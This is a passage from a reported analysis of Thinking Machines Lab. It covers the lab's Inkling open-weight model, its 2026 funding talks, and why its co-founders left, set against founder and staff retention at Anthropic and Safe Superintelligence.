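Thinking Machines, which had reportedly not been training a foundation model when Zoph left, released one on 15 July. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Inkling is a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the network into specialised parts and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. About 41 billion parameters, or 4% of the total, are active at a time. The model therefore takes less computation to run than its full size suggests, but it still needs enough memory to hold all its parameters.

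The lab trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens (small units of data) drawn from text, images, audio and video. Inkling can take in up to a million tokens at once. The company wrote that Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", and recommended it as a base for customers to adapt with Tinker. In one demonstration, staff asked Inkling to turn itself into a model that never uses the letter "e". Inkling wrote the training data and the test, ran the job on Tinker and loaded the result.

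Inkling came very close to an OpenAI model on at least one test. On Design Arena, people compare web applications built by two AI models without knowing which model built which. Inkling scored 1257 on the leaderboard for this work, a negligible three points below OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 1260. The leader, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, scored 1333. But the test covers only one kind of task, and the lab chose to feature it in its own announcement, so the result does not outweigh the lab's admission that stronger models existed.

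For now, the two companies sell different things. OpenAI sells access to its leading models but doesn't release their weights. Customers can run Thinking Machines' Inkling on their own machines, which suits businesses and researchers who want control over their model. The companies compete directly for customers who could either adapt an open model or pay for a stronger closed one. Thinking Machines previewed a smaller version, with 12 billion active parameters, alongside Inkling, and in November it released another open-weight model, Inkling 2 Small.

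A second line of work could bring the lab closer to ChatGPT. In the June interview, Murati showed what the lab calls interaction models, which process sound, text and video in 200-millisecond slices so a person does not have to finish a prompt and wait for an answer. She called the work a start and gave no release date.

The departures do not appear to have deterred investors. On 3 September The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported, citing one person with knowledge of the talks, that the lab was seeking at least $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion. The venture firm Accel, an existing investor, was in talks to lead the round. The Information soon revised the amount upward to between $5 billion and $6 billion, with about half coming from Nvidia. Dina (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* that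 many other outlets kept repeating the $1 billion figure.

The larger figure came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had briefed its investors on the talks. The firm led the lab's seed round, so it should be well informed, but it also gains when the lab's value rises. Dina stressed that the company had not announced anything. The reports describe negotiations and do not establish that the round closed.

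If the terms held, the lab would be worth about $45 billion after the investment, nearly four times its value in July 2025, even though four of its six co-founders had left. That would still be below the $50 billion or so it was seeking before Zoph's exit, and far below OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, which Ortutay and O'Brien reported in May. Part of the money would come from Nvidia, which sells the processors that AI labs need, so the valuation may reflect its interest in financing a future customer as well as its view of what the lab's models and remaining staff are worth.

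## How the lab compares with Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence

Former OpenAI employees also started Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence (SSI), and both companies have kept a larger share of their founders than Thinking Machines has. All seven of Anthropic's founders still led it when it went public in November 2026, according to The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026). SSI has lost one of its three founders, and Thinking Machines has lost four of its six. Anthropic is more than five years old and Thinking Machines is less than two, so Anthropic has had far longer to lose people.

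| | Anthropic | Safe Superintelligence | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders who left OpenAI | Dario and Daniela Amodei and five colleagues, around the end of 2020 | Ilya Sutskever, in May 2024, and Daniel Levy | Mira Murati and five colleagues, August to November 2024 |
| Reason or purpose they gave | Disagreement over how to develop AI safely | To build a safe superintelligence and nothing else | Time to explore; AI that people can understand and customise |
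| Place of safety | Central | Central | One commitment among several |
| First product | Claude, 2023 | No reported launch | Tinker, October 2025 |
| Founders remaining, December 2026 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 6 |

### Safety as a reason for leaving

The common view that all three companies broke away from OpenAI over safety fits Anthropic well. The Week reports that Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left amid disagreements over how to develop AI safely and set up Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela, formerly OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy. InterCapital, an investment site, names the other founders as Chris Olah, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, and writes that the group cited differences over OpenAI's direction on safety. When Anthropic announced its first funding in 2021, it called itself an AI safety and research company. The seven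 founders left before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so they can't have been reacting to the push for consumer products that later frustrated some of Murati's recruits.

SSI's founders planned the company entirely around safety. Sutskever left OpenAI after almost ten years and started SSI a month later with Levy, another former OpenAI researcher, and the investor Daniel Gross. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, describes SSI as a company with one goal, one product and one roadmap, which would develop safety and capability together and stay out of the race for frequent releases. SSI called this approach "scale in peace".

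Safety is less clearly the reason Sutskever left OpenAI. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) attributes his break with Altman to ideology: Sutskever wanted to restrain OpenAI's models and avoid developing them too fast, while Altman wanted to turn the organisation into a profit-making company. But the testimony about Altman at Musk's trial dealt mostly with honesty and management. Even the GPT-4 Turbo episode in Sutskever's memo was about whether Altman had told the truth about a safety review. Sutskever also stayed at OpenAI for six months after Altman's return.

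Murati did not mention safety when she resigned. Her company's stated mission, as Goldman quoted it, was to make AI systems "more widely understood, customizable, and generally capable". There is still a case for calling Thinking Machines a safety breakaway. John Schulman and Lilian Weng had led alignment and safety work at OpenAI, the launch statement included safety commitments, and one of Murati's charges against Altman concerned a safety review.

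Thinking Machines is better described as a research company that made safety commitments than as a lab founded on safety. The best evidence is that Schulman left an alignment job at Anthropic to join Murati. If he had mainly wanted to work at a lab founded on safety, he could have stayed at Anthropic. Murati also said her criticism of Altman was about management, and the known disputes inside her company were about products and authority.

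Thinking Machines Lab's open-weight models also set it apart from Anthropic, which keeps Claude's weights private. Outside researchers can study an open-weight model closely, and the lab had promised to help them do so. But once people have downloaded the weights, the lab can't withdraw the model if someone finds a dangerous use for it.

A company's original purpose is a poor measure of how it behaves later, and Anthropic's has not prevented resignations over safety. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left with that accusation in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Coxon was not a founder, so the count of founders stays at seven.

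### Staff flows between the labs

Observers had noticed the difference in founder exits by January. The day after Murati fired Barret Zoph, Alex Heath wrote in Sources that the number of Anthropic co-founders who had quit was "still zero". The technology writer M.G. Siegler wrote in *OpenAI Transfers Their Drama IP to Thinking Machines Lab* that every AI research lab except Anthropic seemed to be losing co-founders. But companies have few founders, and a company with three loses a third of them when one resigns. Two firms have measured the movement of ordinary staff.

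SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used public LinkedIn profiles to work out what share of employees were still at each lab two years after joining. It was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The Anthropic figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way.

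Anthropic's lead over DeepMind is too small to mean much, since people don't always keep their LinkedIn profiles accurate. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic's rivals were also using strict non-compete agreements, which can keep people who would rather leave. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to dismiss. However, the eight-to-one figure may partly reflect OpenAI's larger staff, since a larger company has more people to lose and SignalFire does not say whether it adjusted for size.

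Zeki Data, a British data company, compiled newer figures in August 2026, again from public information. They cover 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic hired 22 people for every one who left in 2025. The ratio was 5.7 to one at OpenAI and 3 to one at Meta.

This kind of ratio makes fast-growing companies look better, and Anthropic's technical staff grew by about 152% a year, compared with 97% at OpenAI. But growth does not explain the whole difference. If both companies grew at those rates in 2025, the ratios imply that Anthropic lost the equivalent of about 7% of the technical staff it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI about 21%. These estimates are rough because the growth rates are annual averages, and the actual figures for 2025 may have been different.

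Neither SignalFire nor Zeki published figures for Thinking Machines or SSI, so the only data on Murati's lab is a list of individual moves. SignalFire excluded some labs that were too new to measure, and Thinking Machines will not have many employees with two years' service until 2027. Zeki's method leaves out managers and executives, so it would miss some of the most important departures, including that of Zoph, who was chief technology officer.

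### Pay, shares, computing power and products

Kahn and Goldman attributed the January losses to weaknesses that neo labs share. Most can't pay many people as much cash as Meta, Google or OpenAI can. Their shares are riskier than those of listed companies, or of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which were then discussing listings. They may struggle to get enough processors, because Nvidia gives priority to its largest customers. They also have few products and unclear business plans.

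Pay probably explains some of the moves to Meta. Meta hired Gross, SSI's chief executive and a co-founder, in mid-2025, and Andrew Tulloch from Thinking Machines that October. It had reportedly tried to buy both companies first, and Globes carried a report that SSI refused. In January 2026, Kahn and Goldman, Siegler, and WIRED mentioned only Gross's exit among SSI's three founders, so the other two remain unless Levy has left since.

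Pay is a weaker explanation for why people stayed at Anthropic. The employees in SignalFire's sample had completed their two years by early 2025, before Meta's recruiting drive that summer. Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. The news site OODA Loop reported him saying that his staff were staying anyway. A chief executive has an incentive to say that, but Zeki's ratio for 2025 supports him.

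Anthropic's shares may have done more than its salaries to keep people. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the founders held nearly identical stakes of about 240 million shares each. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (CBS News, 2026) valued each stake at roughly $20 billion at the offering price of $83 a share. Nobody who joined in 2021 could have counted on that. Startups commonly release founders' shares to them over about four years. On those terms, the seven could have left in 2025 and kept most of their wealth, much of which they have promised to give away. They were rich enough not to need Meta's money, but that doesn't explain why all seven kept working at Anthropic.

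The risk of holding neo-lab shares fits the moves from Thinking Machines to OpenAI better. In January the lab was struggling to raise money, while OpenAI's employees could hope for a stock market listing within a year or two. Zoph's later move to Google, which is already publicly traded, is also consistent with this. Weng gave her health as the reason for leaving, so her departure is not obviously about shares.

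Evidence for a shortage of computing power is weaker. Kahn and Goldman pointed out that a lab without customers can devote nearly all its processors to research, while the established labs complain that they never have enough. Globes reports that Nvidia is investing about $5 billion in SSI, and SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that SSI has since secured Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. That came about a year after Gross left, so SSI may have been short of computing power when he was there. Thinking Machines had enough computing power to train Inkling, and Weng resigned two weeks after its release.

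The lack of a product does not by itself explain much about why founders leave, as SSI shows most clearly. Sutskever had said the company might release nothing until it found a fundamentally better way to make powerful models safe and controllable. It raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion with no product or revenue, and by August 2026 it had published no research either, according to 机器之心. Yet it had lost one founder, while Thinking Machines, which was selling Tinker, had lost four. No founder left Anthropic in the about two years before it released Claude.

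Disagreement about what to build explains the departures from Thinking Machines better than the lack of products does. People who joined SSI knew they would have to wait for a product. WIRED's *Inside OpenAI’s Raid on Thinking Machines Lab* cited an unnamed source at Thinking Machines who described long discussions and "misalignment on what the company wanted to build". SSI may yet face the same strain. Globes reported in August 2026 that investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress, and that one of them, Gavin Baker, expected a first model within days. No launch had been reported by early December.

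Google DeepMind has the cash, tradable shares, processors and products that Kahn and Goldman thought the neo labs lacked. Yet it went from hiring about 12 people for each departure in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. In August its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three colleagues to start a company. One former engineer told Nolan that people who thought they had joined a research lab "were suddenly asked to build products". That complaint is the reverse of the one at Thinking Machines, but it closely resembles the frustration that led researchers to leave OpenAI for Murati's lab.

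### Founders and control

WIRED described the January exits as part of an industry-wide pattern. It listed Gross alongside Igor Babuschkin, who left Elon Musk's xAI, and Yann LeCun, who left Meta, and guessed that the upheavals would continue as long as researchers could easily raise billion-dollar seed rounds. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Is Tearing Apart His Former Colleague's Startup* called the pattern a "revolving door" and noted that some researchers Meta had hired from OpenAI returned to OpenAI in under a month. It still found the loss of half of Murati's co-founders surprising.

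Readily available funding explains how Thinking Machines came to exist better than it explains why people left. Murati raised a record seed round, and Dean and his colleagues have started a company. But Zoph, Luke Metz, Weng, Tulloch and Gross all went to large, established companies. Anthropic has gained from the same movement of staff. Haranas (2026), in *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*, counts co-founders of OpenAI and of xAI among Anthropic's recruits.

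WIRED and Heath both compared the week of Zoph's firing to OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. Both episodes began with a dispute over who should be in charge, which Kahn and Goldman's list leaves out. Siegler mentioned reports that Murati had asked investors for an unusual degree of control, and perhaps got it. Anthropic's founders own equal shares, which may have made such disputes less likely, although equal ownership does not mean equal authority, and Dario Amodei is chief executive.

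The way each group formed may also matter. Anthropic's seven co-founders left OpenAI over a disagreement they shared. Murati's co-founders left OpenAI at different times over about four months, for different stated reasons, and she brought them together afterwards. One of them had gone to Anthropic first. SSI's founders agreed on a single goal from the first day, but its chief executive still left for Meta after about a year.
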